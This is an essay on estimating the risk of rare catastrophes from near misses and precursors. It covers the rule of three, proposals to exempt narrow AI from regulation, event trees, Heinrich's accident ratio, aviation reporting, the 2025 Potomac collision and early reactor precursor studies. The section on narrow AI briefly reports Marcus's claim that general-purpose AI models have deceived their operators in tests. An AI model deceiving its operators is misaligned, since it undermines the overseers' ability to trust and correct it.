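# Estimating the risk of catastrophe from near misses in automated systems

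## What a near miss says about an accident that has not happened

Near-miss analysis means estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe from events that could have become one but did not. Engineers and regulators use it for catastrophes that are too rare for counting them to give a good estimate, such as reactor meltdowns and airliner crashes. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run such a programme since 1979. A serious accident usually needs several things to go wrong together. Partial combinations occur much more often than the full one, so analysts can count those instead.

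The alternative is to look only at accidents, which gives little information while there are none. Suppose an operation has run n times without a catastrophe, and each run independently has the same small probability p of one. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any larger, the chance of a clean record would be below 5%, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p.

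Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who reported series of operations without a death to use it. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?", and recommended it for n above 30. For shorter series the exact bound is somewhat lower than the rule gives. After ten runs without an event, the exact bound is 26% and the rule gives 30%.

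The same bound holds for continuous operation if n is the exposure, or amount of operation, measured in units such as reactor-years, flights or miles. A hundred years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above three per hundred years. To show using this bound that a catastrophe happens less than once in 10,000 years, an operator would need 30,000 years without one.

Even that is generous to the operator. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) states the rule for independent trials, and trials of automated systems are often not independent. A thousand cars running the same driving software are not a thousand independent tests of a fault that every copy contains. If none of them has met the situation that triggers the fault, their combined mileage has not tested it at all. A major software update also makes it uncertain how much of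 the earlier mileage still counts.

### Proposals to exempt narrow AI

Several AI policy proposals would restrict the most general systems and leave narrow ones largely free. A narrow system is built for one kind of task, such as driving, trading or flight control, however capable it is at that task. People sometimes cite the clean or comparatively good record of narrow systems as a reason to trust them, so it matters for these proposals that a clean record is weak evidence of safety.

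*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the most developed version of the exemption. Aguirre, a physicist who directs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that the risk is most acute in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm even without proof of fault. Developers of systems that lack one of the three properties could claim a safe harbour. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would remain subject to the considerable regulation that already covers it, without the extra liability.

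Other proposals draw the line in different places. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would cap the computation used to train a model. It would let the treaty's technical body grant exceptions, even above the cap, for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it deems safe. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", along with any system able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. A system that only drove would fall outside the first clause however well it drove, and presumably outside the second.

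The case for these exemptions rests mostly on how the systems are designed. Aguirre argues that people can keep narrow tools under control. Marcus (2025), in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, contrasts general models, which have deceived their operators in tests, with Waymo's driving systems and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, whose narrower operating parameters rule out such misbehaviour. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification (2026) that he would forgo general superintelligence and take the benefits from narrow systems. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he said that accidents with AI tools "usually have limited scope". Supporters appeal to the safety record more casually. The forum post *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, for instance, cites the better-than-human safety record of driverless vehicles in arguing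 for specialised systems.

These claims differ in kind, so evidence for one does not support the others. Marcus may well be right that a driving system will not blackmail anyone, but a car can kill someone without deceiving its operator. A better-than-human record measures how often ordinary crashes happen, but does not measure how often a single fault might affect a whole fleet at once. Yampolskiy's remark is about how large accidents "usually" are, so it does not cover the exceptions, which are the cases a catastrophe estimate is meant to address.

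Aguirre asks for more than a record without accidents. Where a system acts autonomously, he wants a guarantee that limits what it can do, in the form of a probability and "a reason to believe that number". Other safety-critical fields provide this when they publish expected numbers of accidents. The rule of three also gives a number and a reason to believe it, but for rare catastrophes the number is usually far too large to be reassuring. Near misses are one way to look for a better estimate.

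It is also hard to decide which systems are narrow enough for the exemption. Aguirre told the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025), that autonomous vehicles are "not that narrow", because it is hard to specify what good driving consists of. PauseAI, in *mitigating pause failures*, would exempt very narrow models such as the image classifiers in self-driving cars, but it expects strong incentives to broaden the definition of "narrow". Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that expertise in one dangerous field, such as biology, is enough for a disaster. Aguirre partly agrees, and would probably put an expert virology system in a stricter tier even if it were narrow and passive. Much of that danger comes from deliberate misuse, for which accident statistics are a poor guide because an attacker chooses the sequence of events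 instead of waiting for it to happen.

### Near misses, precursors and barriers

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. An accident precursor is an observed event or condition that forms part of a known or plausible sequence leading to an accident. The second term is broader because it includes hidden faults that never came close to causing harm. If a routine test shows that a backup generator would not have started, the plant has had a precursor but not a near miss. The 1982 reactor study that Sattison describes already used this broader concept. It included equipment failures that would have led to severe damage only in combination with further events that its analysts had to imagine.

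There is no settled usage in AI on whether a near miss counts as an incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts "near harm" events, whereas the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred. They also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses with AI, although mature high-risk industries formally track near misses to detect danger.

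Most of the remaining terms come from reactor safety. An initiating event is the disturbance that starts a possible accident sequence, such as a loss of power or a faulty software update. A barrier is anything that can stop the sequence before it causes harm, such as a backup system, an automatic cut-off or a human operator. An event tree is a diagram that follows an initiating event through the success or failure of each barrier and gives the probability of each path. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) contrasts this forward-looking method with fault tree analysis, which starts from a failure of the whole system and works back to its causes. A probabilistic risk assessment combines event trees with failure data to model a whole system and estimate how often accidents occur.

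An analyst can use an event tree to calculate the conditional accident probability of an observed event, which is the probability that the event would have ended in the accident, given what had already failed. If a disturbance gets past every barrier but one, and the last barrier fails one time in twenty in those circumstances, the conditional accident probability is 5%. For reactors, the accident is damage to the core, and the probability is called the conditional core damage probability (CCDP).

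The phrase "in those circumstances" matters because of common-cause failure, in which several components, barriers or copies of a system fail for one shared reason. Two cut-offs that share a power supply give much less protection than two with separate supplies, even if each cut-off is just as reliable when tested alone.

### From near misses to a rate

Analysts have used three methods to estimate the risk of catastrophe from less serious events. Some multiply a count of minor events by a fixed ratio of serious accidents to minor ones. Others weight each event by the probability that such an event leads to an accident, then add up the weights, as the US regulator's analysts first did for reactors. A third group fits a distribution to recorded losses, in money or lives, and extends it to losses larger than any yet seen.

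Extending a distribution in this way is risky when it has a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are likely enough to dominate the total. The shape parameter ξ measures how heavy the tail is. When ξ is 1 or more, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average of past losses never settles on a stable value, however long the record.

### An invented example with three barriers

A small calculation shows the gain from near misses and the assumption it depends on. In this example, an automated water-treatment plant has 1,000 disturbances a year, each of which could end in a dangerous overdose of chlorine. A software check reviews every dosing command. If it misses the problem, an automatic cut-off reads a chlorine sensor and can close the valve. If the cut-off fails too, an operator watching a display can close the valve by hand. Each of these three barriers fails 1 time in 20.

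If the barriers fail independently, 50 disturbances a year get past the software check, 2.5 of those also get past the cut-off, and 0.125 get past the operator too, which means a catastrophe about once every eight years on average. The right-hand column below changes one assumption. The operator's display now takes its reading from the same sensor as the cut-off, so the operator fails 1 time in 4 when the cut-off has failed.

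| Expected number per year | Independent barriers | Shared sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Past the software check | 50 | 50 |
| Past the cut-off as well | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stopped by the operator | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| Catastrophes | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| *Chance of four years without a catastrophe* | *61%* | *8%* |

The independent plant will probably go four years without a catastrophe, since e^(−0.125 × 4) is 0.61. From that clean record alone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year, six times the true rate. But over the same four years, about ten disturbances get past the first two barriers, and nearly all of them end as near misses. A manager who divides those ten disturbances by four years and multiplies by the operator's failure probability of 1 in 20 gets the true rate, 0.125 catastrophes a year, before any catastrophe has happened.

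At 95% confidence, a count of ten near misses is compatible with an expected count of about 5 to 18, which puts the catastrophe rate between 0.06 and 0.23 a year. This is much more precise than knowing only that the rate is below 0.75. But the near misses measure only how often disturbances get past the first two barriers, so the manager had to get the operator's failure rate of 1 in 20 from another source.

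In the plant with the shared sensor, that borrowed figure is wrong, and the true rate is 0.625 a year, or about one catastrophe every nineteen months. Disturbances get past the first two barriers as often as before, so the manager's method again gives 0.125, a fifth of the true rate. The expected number of disturbances that the operator stops over four years falls from 9.5 to 7.5, but a count of that size varies by about three either way through chance alone, so nobody could tell the two plants apart by counting near misses.

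Testing the operator separately may not help either. An operator who fails 1 time in 4 when the cut-off has failed, and about 1 time in 25 when it has worked, fails 1 time in 20 overall. Drills with a working sensor would give a failure rate of about 1 in 25, slightly better than the one in the manager's calculation.

A long enough clean record would eventually expose the error. Four years without a catastrophe are about seven times as likely in the independent plant as in the plant with the shared sensor, which is evidence for independence but falls short of the usual standard. The shared-sensor plant's rate of 0.625 catastrophes a year is still below the upper bound of 0.75, and ten successful interventions in a row are consistent with an operator who fails up to 26% of the time. A fifth clean year would lower the bound to 0.6, but if the sensor is shared, the plant has less than a 5% chance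 of going five years without a catastrophe.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a related criticism of the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, which pictures barriers as slices with holes that occasionally line up. According to the paper, the model assumes random failure, whereas risk depends on how the system is put together. This objection applies more to the left-hand column of the table than to event trees in general, since a tree can include a probability of 1 in 4 on its last branch if the analyst knows to put it there. At the plant, that requires finding out why the cut-off failed in each near miss and checking whether the cut-off and the operator's display rely on the same sensor.

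## Accident ratios and aviation reporting, 1931–2026

Fixed ratios are the oldest way to estimate serious accidents from minor ones, and they need the least data. The best-known ratio comes from *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) by H. W. Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company in the United States. He estimated that of every 330 industrial accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

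### Where Heinrich's ratio came from

Nobody has found the records behind the ratio. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) describes a failed search for them. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, said he had only the earlier editions to work from.

Suitable records were scarce. Two years before the book came out, Heinrich complained in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* that engineers lacked usable statistics on the causes of accidents. Insurers recorded which machine had injured a worker, but not why the accident happened. If a worker took the guard off a lathe against instructions and the gears injured him, the insurer filed the case under gears. Accidents that injured nobody rarely produced a record, though the ratio includes 300 of them for each major injury.

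Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents from one edition to the next without explaining why. In the first edition, he said they all had the same cause. In the second, he dropped that claim and called them accidents "of the same kind", and in the third he added that they involved the same person. He credited the figures to "a most interesting and absorbing study" in the first three editions, and to a study of over 5,000 cases in the fourth (1959). Manuele points out that, by Heinrich's ratio, more than 4,500 of those cases would have been harmless events, and he doubts that such a collection existed. These problems leave the ratio without any evidence that others can check, but they do not prove it wrong. Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, cites a reply to Manuele by Paul Difford, who objected that no research shows Heinrich to be incorrect.

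Many people who use the ratio also misread it. Heinrich counted as "major" any injury that an employer reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner, and he noted that most of these were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments. His minor injuries were scratches and bruises that needed only first aid. Manuele describes a safety director who thought that one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year had confirmed the ratio, but all 31 were major by Heinrich's definition. Heinrich's 1 in 300 is therefore not an estimate for deaths, let alone catastrophes.

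### Ratios in other industries

Later studies produced many other ratios. Rebbitt collected the following figures, taking the British ones from a 1994 publication by the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator.

| Study or industry | Most serious category | Harmless events for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | Major injury | 300 |
| Bird and Germain, 1969 | Major injury | 600 |
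| Fletcher, 1972 | Major injury | 175, including damage-only events |
| Tye, 1975 | Death | 400 |
| ConocoPhillips, 2003 | Death | 3,000 (an estimate) |
| British food manufacturing | Reportable injury | 48 |
| British oil production | Reportable injury | 126 |
| A British hospital | Reportable injury | 195 |
| British construction | Reportable injury | 3,569 |

More data did not produce a consistent accident ratio. Bird analysed 1,753,498 accident reports, according to *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian intensive-care units, and his ratio of harmless events to major injuries was twice Heinrich's. Ratios also vary by industry and over time. The British figures for food manufacturing and construction differ by a factor of 74, and in British labour force surveys the number of lesser injuries per major injury rose from 12 in 1990 to 20 in 1995–96.

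Rebbitt still thinks a company can learn from tracking its own ratio, since a sudden change may mean that staff have stopped reporting or that a new hazard has appeared. This use is sensible, but the ratio cannot give the probability of a kind of accident the company has never had.

### Minor and serious accidents with different causes

A ratio could differ between industries and still work within one, as long as minor and serious accidents there have the same causes. Heinrich thought they mostly did. Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, told Safety+Health in *Examining the foundation* that in the late 1980s the exposures that killed people were unrelated to the sprains and strains in the injury reports. When he and his colleagues told senior management this, they met a widespread belief that nearly eliminating minor injuries would also eliminate deaths.

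US insurance claims also suggest that minor and serious injuries have separate causes. Manuele finds that between 1999 and 2003, the percentage fall in the number of claims under $2,000 was about three times that for claims of $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times that for claims above $50,000. Rebbitt cites a 2013 study by Mendeloff and Burns, which found that US states with low rates of non-fatal construction injuries had high rates of construction deaths. Poor reporting may explain part of that result, because an employer can leave a sprain out of the records much more easily than a death. Either way, a low count of minor injuries would be a poor guide to the number of deaths.

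A hypothetical example shows how a ratio can fail even if it starts out right. Each year a warehouse has 2,900 slips, which are always harmless, and 100 near misses with forklift trucks. Forklifts also kill one worker a year on average, so there is one death for every 3,000 harmless events. A new floor then prevents nine in ten slips, which reduces the harmless events to 390 a year. Applying the ratio now gives an estimate of 0.13 deaths a year, although forklifts still kill one worker a year on average.

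*Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?*, which also used thought experiments, concluded that a fixed ratio has "a dubious logical foundation". However, *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* lists recent applications of the idea to railways and construction, and cites researchers who used statistical methods to support it for occupational accidents.

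Manuele makes an exception for accidents that involve a source of high energy, such as a moving vehicle or an electrical contact. Frequent accidents of this kind may predict severe ones. In the warehouse, the manager would therefore count forklift near misses and ignore slips. This count would be much more informative, but the manager would still need to know how many such near misses occur for each death.

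### Turchin's estimate for global catastrophes

Turchin, who writes about risks to humanity's survival, applied accident ratios to nuclear war and pandemics in a forum post, *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*. He knew of more than ten but fewer than a hundred incidents in which the world had come close to nuclear war, and he also counted outbreaks such as Ebola and swine flu as near misses. He found industrial ratios ranging from 50 to 3,000 near misses per accident.

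He chose 1 in 100 because the kind of catastrophe with the fewest near misses per disaster would contribute most of the total risk, so the high end of the range mattered most. He estimated that near misses happened about once a year, perhaps more often, and concluded that a global catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years if safety did not improve.

One reader objected that this reasoning needs many kinds of catastrophe. A few of them would then probably have ratios as high as 1 in 100, but Turchin considered only two kinds, and both might have much lower ratios. The reader then tried a range of assumptions for nuclear war, with 63 years of cold war per century. One near miss a year and a ratio of 1 in 100 gave 0.63 nuclear winters per century, which implies a 47% chance of at least one. One near miss a decade and a ratio of 1 in 3,000 gave 0.0021, which is 300 times lower. The change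 in ratio accounts for a factor of 30 of that difference.

The absence of a nuclear war so far does little to narrow this range. If there have been 50 near misses, the chance of surviving all of them is 61% at a ratio of 1 in 100 and 98% at 1 in 3,000, so survival only slightly favours the lower ratio. Turchin also suspects that the public knows of just one nuclear near miss in ten. If so, the historical count is too low to use with a ratio derived from well-recorded industrial accidents.

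### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation regulators began collecting reports of near misses mainly to find hazards, not to calculate accident rates. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain ridge in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach while they were still far from the runway. They took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was too low for the ridge ahead. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance on the same approach and had narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

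The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, therefore took over the reports in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since.

Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send in reports. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, explains in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that NASA's experts first screen them for urgent hazards and alert the organisations concerned. Analysts then combine reports of the same event, remove anything that would identify the people involved and publish the result in a searchable database. Federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

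People who report also get limited immunity. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a fine or suspend a licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. It can still record the violation. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it does not protect people the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

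These incentives bring in reports that NASA would otherwise never see, but they also make the number of reports a poor measure of how often something happens. Pilots have a good reason to report when they fear a penalty, but not when they noticed nothing wrong. NASA warns that nobody can infer from the reports how common a problem is. The number of reports can at best set a lower limit on the number of events.

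The reports are more useful for learning how accidents might happen. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) used language models to draft accident scenarios from these reports. They score a scenario's plausibility by checking whether its combinations of causes have ever occurred, without counting how often. They state that their method does not predict how likely an event is.

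### Automatic data and scores for remaining barriers

Automatic records capture events whether or not anyone files a report. Airlines download data from flight recorders, and radar systems store the positions of aircraft. Large airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if a collision seems imminent, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. Analysts can count all the events in these records and divide by the number of flights, which they cannot sensibly do with voluntary reports.

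Automatic records usually lack context. Two aircraft that pass 1,000 feet apart may be in serious danger, or one pilot may have the other aircraft in sight and be steering clear of it. The two cases look the same on radar, but the barriers preventing a collision are very different.

The ARMS working group, a team of aviation safety specialists, published a scoring scheme called event risk classification in 2010. It scores an event by the most credible accident it could have become and how effective the remaining barriers were. An event that could have led to a catastrophic accident scores 50 if the remaining barriers were effective, 102 if their effectiveness was limited, 500 if it was minimal and 2,500 if only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident. Events that could have led only to less serious accidents get lower scores, and an event that could not have led to an accident scores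 1.

An airline can add up these scores over a year. In the total, one event in which only luck prevented a catastrophe counts as much as 50 events with effective barriers, whereas a fixed ratio gives all 51 the same weight. The scores are judgements about relative danger, so a total of 5,000 cannot be converted into a number of accidents per year. Reactor analysts do calculate a probability for each event, called the conditional core damage probability.

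### The Washington collision of January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

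The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with an altitude limit of 200 feet, and the jet was descending towards runway 33. They collided at about 278 feet, but the NTSB calculated that even a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shoreline would have had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an airplane on the normal approach to runway 33, and less if it flew further out over the river. Safety depended heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other.

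Many close encounters preceded the collision, but the count depends on the source and the definition. The table gives some of the NTSB's figures for airplanes and helicopters near the airport.

| Source | Period | Events | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports of close calls | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Reports by controllers under mandatory rules | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Reports by pilots through their airlines | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
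| Radar: within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 | 26 |
| Radar: within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 210 | 65 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |

The airport had 944,179 commercial operations during the period of the radar counts, so the 85 closest radar events amount to about one in every 11,000 operations. The Army's reporting system contained no reports of near misses in the area. A former quality-control specialist at the airport's control tower told investigators that management often discouraged reports of lost separation because they made the facility "look bad".

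Suppose an analyst had tried to predict the collision from these counts at the end of 2024. The next table shows the average time between collisions under three of the ratios Turchin considered.

| Events counted as near misses | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | 4 years | 11 years | 115 years |
| Within 600 feet and 400 feet | 1.5 years | 5 years | 46 years |
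| Within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | 8 days | 23 days | 8 months |

If only the 85 closest events count as near misses, a ratio of 1 in 300 implies an urgent problem, while 1 in 3,000 implies a collision about once a century. The bottom row is plainly wrong, since airplanes and helicopters were not colliding there every few weeks or months. A ratio is usable only with the definition of a near miss that produced it, and ratios from factories and building sites do not define near misses in feet.

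The collision is weak evidence about the ratio. The chance of at least one collision in 85 close events is about 25% if 1 in 300 leads to a collision and about 3% if 1 in 3,000 does, so a collision is roughly nine times as likely under the higher ratio. However, investigators examined this airport so closely because a collision had happened there, and a fair test would also include the close events at every airport that has not had one.

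The data were much better at showing where the danger was. All 85 of the closest events happened while the airplane was arriving. When the FAA mapped encounters on Routes 1 and 4 between January 2018 and February 2025, one concentration was in the area of the collision. Controllers at the tower had already reached a similar conclusion without any calculation. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet nearby in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4 and asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA did not adopt the route changes, and it rejected the hotspots, saying the term applied to movements on the ground.

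The FAA collected and screened large amounts of data, but its national monitoring did not single out Washington, partly because the analyses combined all of an airport's traffic and did not look separately at helicopters. The airport's rate of resolution advisories also looked reassuring, at 13.9 per 10,000 flights against a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. But the collision-avoidance system suppresses these advisories below 900 feet to avoid nuisance alarms, so the rate excluded encounters at the height where the two aircraft collided. The jet's crew received a general traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision, but no instruction to climb or descend.

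Another FAA system used radar data to score encounters automatically by the distance between aircraft and their closing speed. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it flagged 874 encounters around the airport for human review. Reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the encounters as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in those years. The FAA did not routinely compile the distances between aircraft to look for patterns. It also could not show that it had done the annual helicopter route reviews its own orders required.

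In 2022 the FAA introduced a barrier analysis review to examine individual encounters and wider trends for factors that raised or lowered risk. The FAA withdrew it for revision after three months. When the NTSB completed its report in January 2026, the FAA was using the revised version only in limited areas and had no timetable for extending it nationwide.

Soon after the collision, the FAA restricted helicopter traffic near the airport, and in March 2025 it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said at the time that "the data was there," FlightGlobal reported. According to Michigan Public's *'There's a serious safety issue,' investigators say following DCA midair collision* (2025), he also said that the FAA was deploying AI tools to search its data for hazards. The FAA has since used aircraft position records to look for conflicts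 on helicopter routes at other airports.

In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the NTSB's board that successive estimates of the number of close encounters had conflicted and that no standard definition existed. The NTSB has asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition and to publish a database of encounters with their locations. It also wants the FAA to tell operators promptly when their aircraft are involved, because helicopter operators near Washington had often not known they were setting off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

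With a public database, analysts could compare airports and see whether encounters are becoming more frequent. To estimate the probability of a collision, they would also need to know which barriers were still working in each encounter, especially whether either pilot had seen the other aircraft. The radar counts from Washington do not include that information.

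## The first estimate of reactor core damage from near misses, 1975–1983

Reactor analysts had the information that the radar counts at Washington lacked. US nuclear plants reported which safety systems had failed, and from 1975 analysts had a model of how such failures could combine to cause an accident.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The model came from the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400. Sattison describes the study as the first probabilistic risk assessment of a commercial nuclear power plant. WASH-1400 drew event trees for disturbances such as a burst pipe, and used the failure rates of each safety system's pumps, valves and generators to estimate how often that system would fail. It estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

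The regulator then asked an independent group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Such a model includes only the sequences its makers have thought of, and in 1978 the group warned that unidentified sequences might add a little to the risk. It recommended using the methods of WASH-1400 to analyse real precursors as they occurred.

The following year, on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its main feedwater, the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. Closed valves blocked the backup supply, and a relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. Part of the core melted. A relief valve had also stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse in Ohio, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, without damaging the core. Work on the precursor programme began at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on 15 June 1979, eleven weeks after the accident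 at Three Mile Island.

### From 19,400 reports to 169 precursors

Minarick and Kukielka published the first results in June 1982, in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They searched the reports that US plants had filed between 1969 and 1979, a period covering 432 reactor-years. Both worked for a contractor, Science Applications, and did the study at Oak Ridge for the regulator.

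The analysts started with short abstracts of about 19,400 reports. Many described a single component failure that left the safety system working. The analysts kept a report if, for example, a safety system had failed when the plant needed it, two or more things had failed, or the plant had lost all its off-site power. That left 529 reports, which they read in full alongside the plants' design documents. They classed 169 of these as precursors because an essential safety function had failed, more than one had deteriorated, or an unusual initiating event had occurred.

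When the team rechecked a tenth of the abstracts, they found four more precursors and estimated that their search had caught 83% of the total, according to minutes of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the regulator (ACRS, 1983).

Next, the analysts placed each precursor on an event tree. They used one standard set of trees for pressurised-water reactors and another for boiling-water reactors, the two designs in US commercial use. Each set covered four initiating events: loss of main feedwater, loss of off-site power, a small coolant leak, and a steam-line break. The branches represented broad functions, such as injecting water at high pressure, rather than each plant's particular equipment.

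If the precursor was an initiating event, the analysts used the tree to calculate its conditional accident probability, assigning the usual failure probability to each barrier that had not already failed. If the precursor was a hidden fault, they also had to estimate the chance of an initiating event while the fault lasted.

The ACRS minutes include an example of a hidden fault. In February 1973, a test at Maine Yankee showed that ice was blocking valves in the emergency injection system, which the plant would have needed after a small coolant leak. Minarick and Kukielka estimated that such leaks happened 8.3 × 10⁻³ times per reactor-year and recorded the fault as lasting 360 hours. The expected number of leaks in that time is 8.3 × 10⁻³ × 360/8,760, or about 0.0003, so the probability of core damage by this route was at most that.

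Even this figure was probably too high. The ice storm had struck earlier on the day of the test, so the valves may have been frozen for only a few hours. When a test revealed a fault, the analysts normally assumed that it had lasted for half the interval between tests, which is 360 hours if tests are 30 days apart.

### Failure probabilities from the same reports

Most of the usual failure probabilities came from the same reports. For each safety function, the analysts counted the failures and divided by the number of times tests or real events had required it. They weighted each failure by the chance that operators would not have fixed it in time. The weight was 0.1 if operators could easily have fixed the fault from the control room, 0.5 if someone could have repaired it at the equipment, and 1 if no quick repair was possible.

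The table shows the eight failures they counted for auxiliary feedwater, the backup supply that failed at Three Mile Island.

| Date | Reactor | Fault | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1973 | Turkey Point 4 | Missing fuses, so the pumps did not start automatically | 0.1 |
| April 1974 | Point Beach 1 | Clogged strainers | 1.0 |
| May 1974 | Turkey Point 3 | Overtightened packing around the pumps | 1.0 |
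| November 1975 | Kewaunee | Clogged strainers | 1.0 |
| December 1977 | Davis-Besse 1 | Loss of pump control | 1.0 |
| March 1978 | Rancho Seco | Instrument failure | 1.0 |
| March 1978 | Farley 1 | Pump failed to start and bypass valves were open | 0.5 |
| March 1979 | Three Mile Island 2 | Closed valves | 0.5 |

The weights add up to 6.1. The analysts estimated that plants had called on the system 5,624 times. Dividing 6.1 by 5,624 gives a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻³ per call, or about 1 in 900. WASH-1400 gave 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, about thirty times lower.

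Several of these were common-cause failures that disabled more than one pump. Clogged strainers stopped the pumps at Point Beach, and the same fault appeared at Kewaunee nineteen months later. A count of real failures includes such cases even if nobody anticipated the shared cause.

The count had errors in both directions. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983), written for Minarick and Kukielka's own firm, found that the calculation used the operating experience of all reactors, although only pressurised-water reactors have this system. This made the failure probability too low. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had set up after Three Mile Island, thought the probability was five times too high. It argued, for instance, that the pumps at Davis-Besse had started and that the plant had never lost the function.

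### A worked example: the Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, a fire in a cable room at Browns Ferry in Alabama disabled many of Unit 1's safety systems. Operators shut the reactor down about half an hour after the fire started, but they soon lost the normal route for removing heat and the main pumps for injecting water at high pressure. They opened relief valves to lower the pressure enough for other pumps to supply water. At 6 p.m. the valves closed because their air supply had failed, and the operators did not regain control of them until 9:50 p.m. Normal shutdown cooling resumed early the next morning, and the water stayed above the fuel throughout.

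Minarick and Kukielka used their tree for loss of feedwater at a boiling-water reactor. The table gives the probability of failure at each branch, with INPO's figures for comparison.

| Branch | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure injection | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure injection | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Long-term cooling | about 0.1 | not included |
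| *Probability of core damage* | *0.39* | *under 0.0036* |

The reactor had shut down successfully, so that branch adds almost nothing. High-pressure injection had failed, so its failure probability is 1. The core then avoids damage only if operators lower the pressure, pumps inject water at low pressure and long-term cooling works. Core damage can therefore happen in three ways:

- Operators fail to lower the pressure: 0.25.
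- They lower it, but low-pressure injection fails: 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075.
- Both of those work, but long-term cooling fails: 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0675.

These add up to 0.39. The published total implies a value of 0.1 for long-term cooling. With INPO's values, the same calculation gives 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.0035, more than a hundred times lower.

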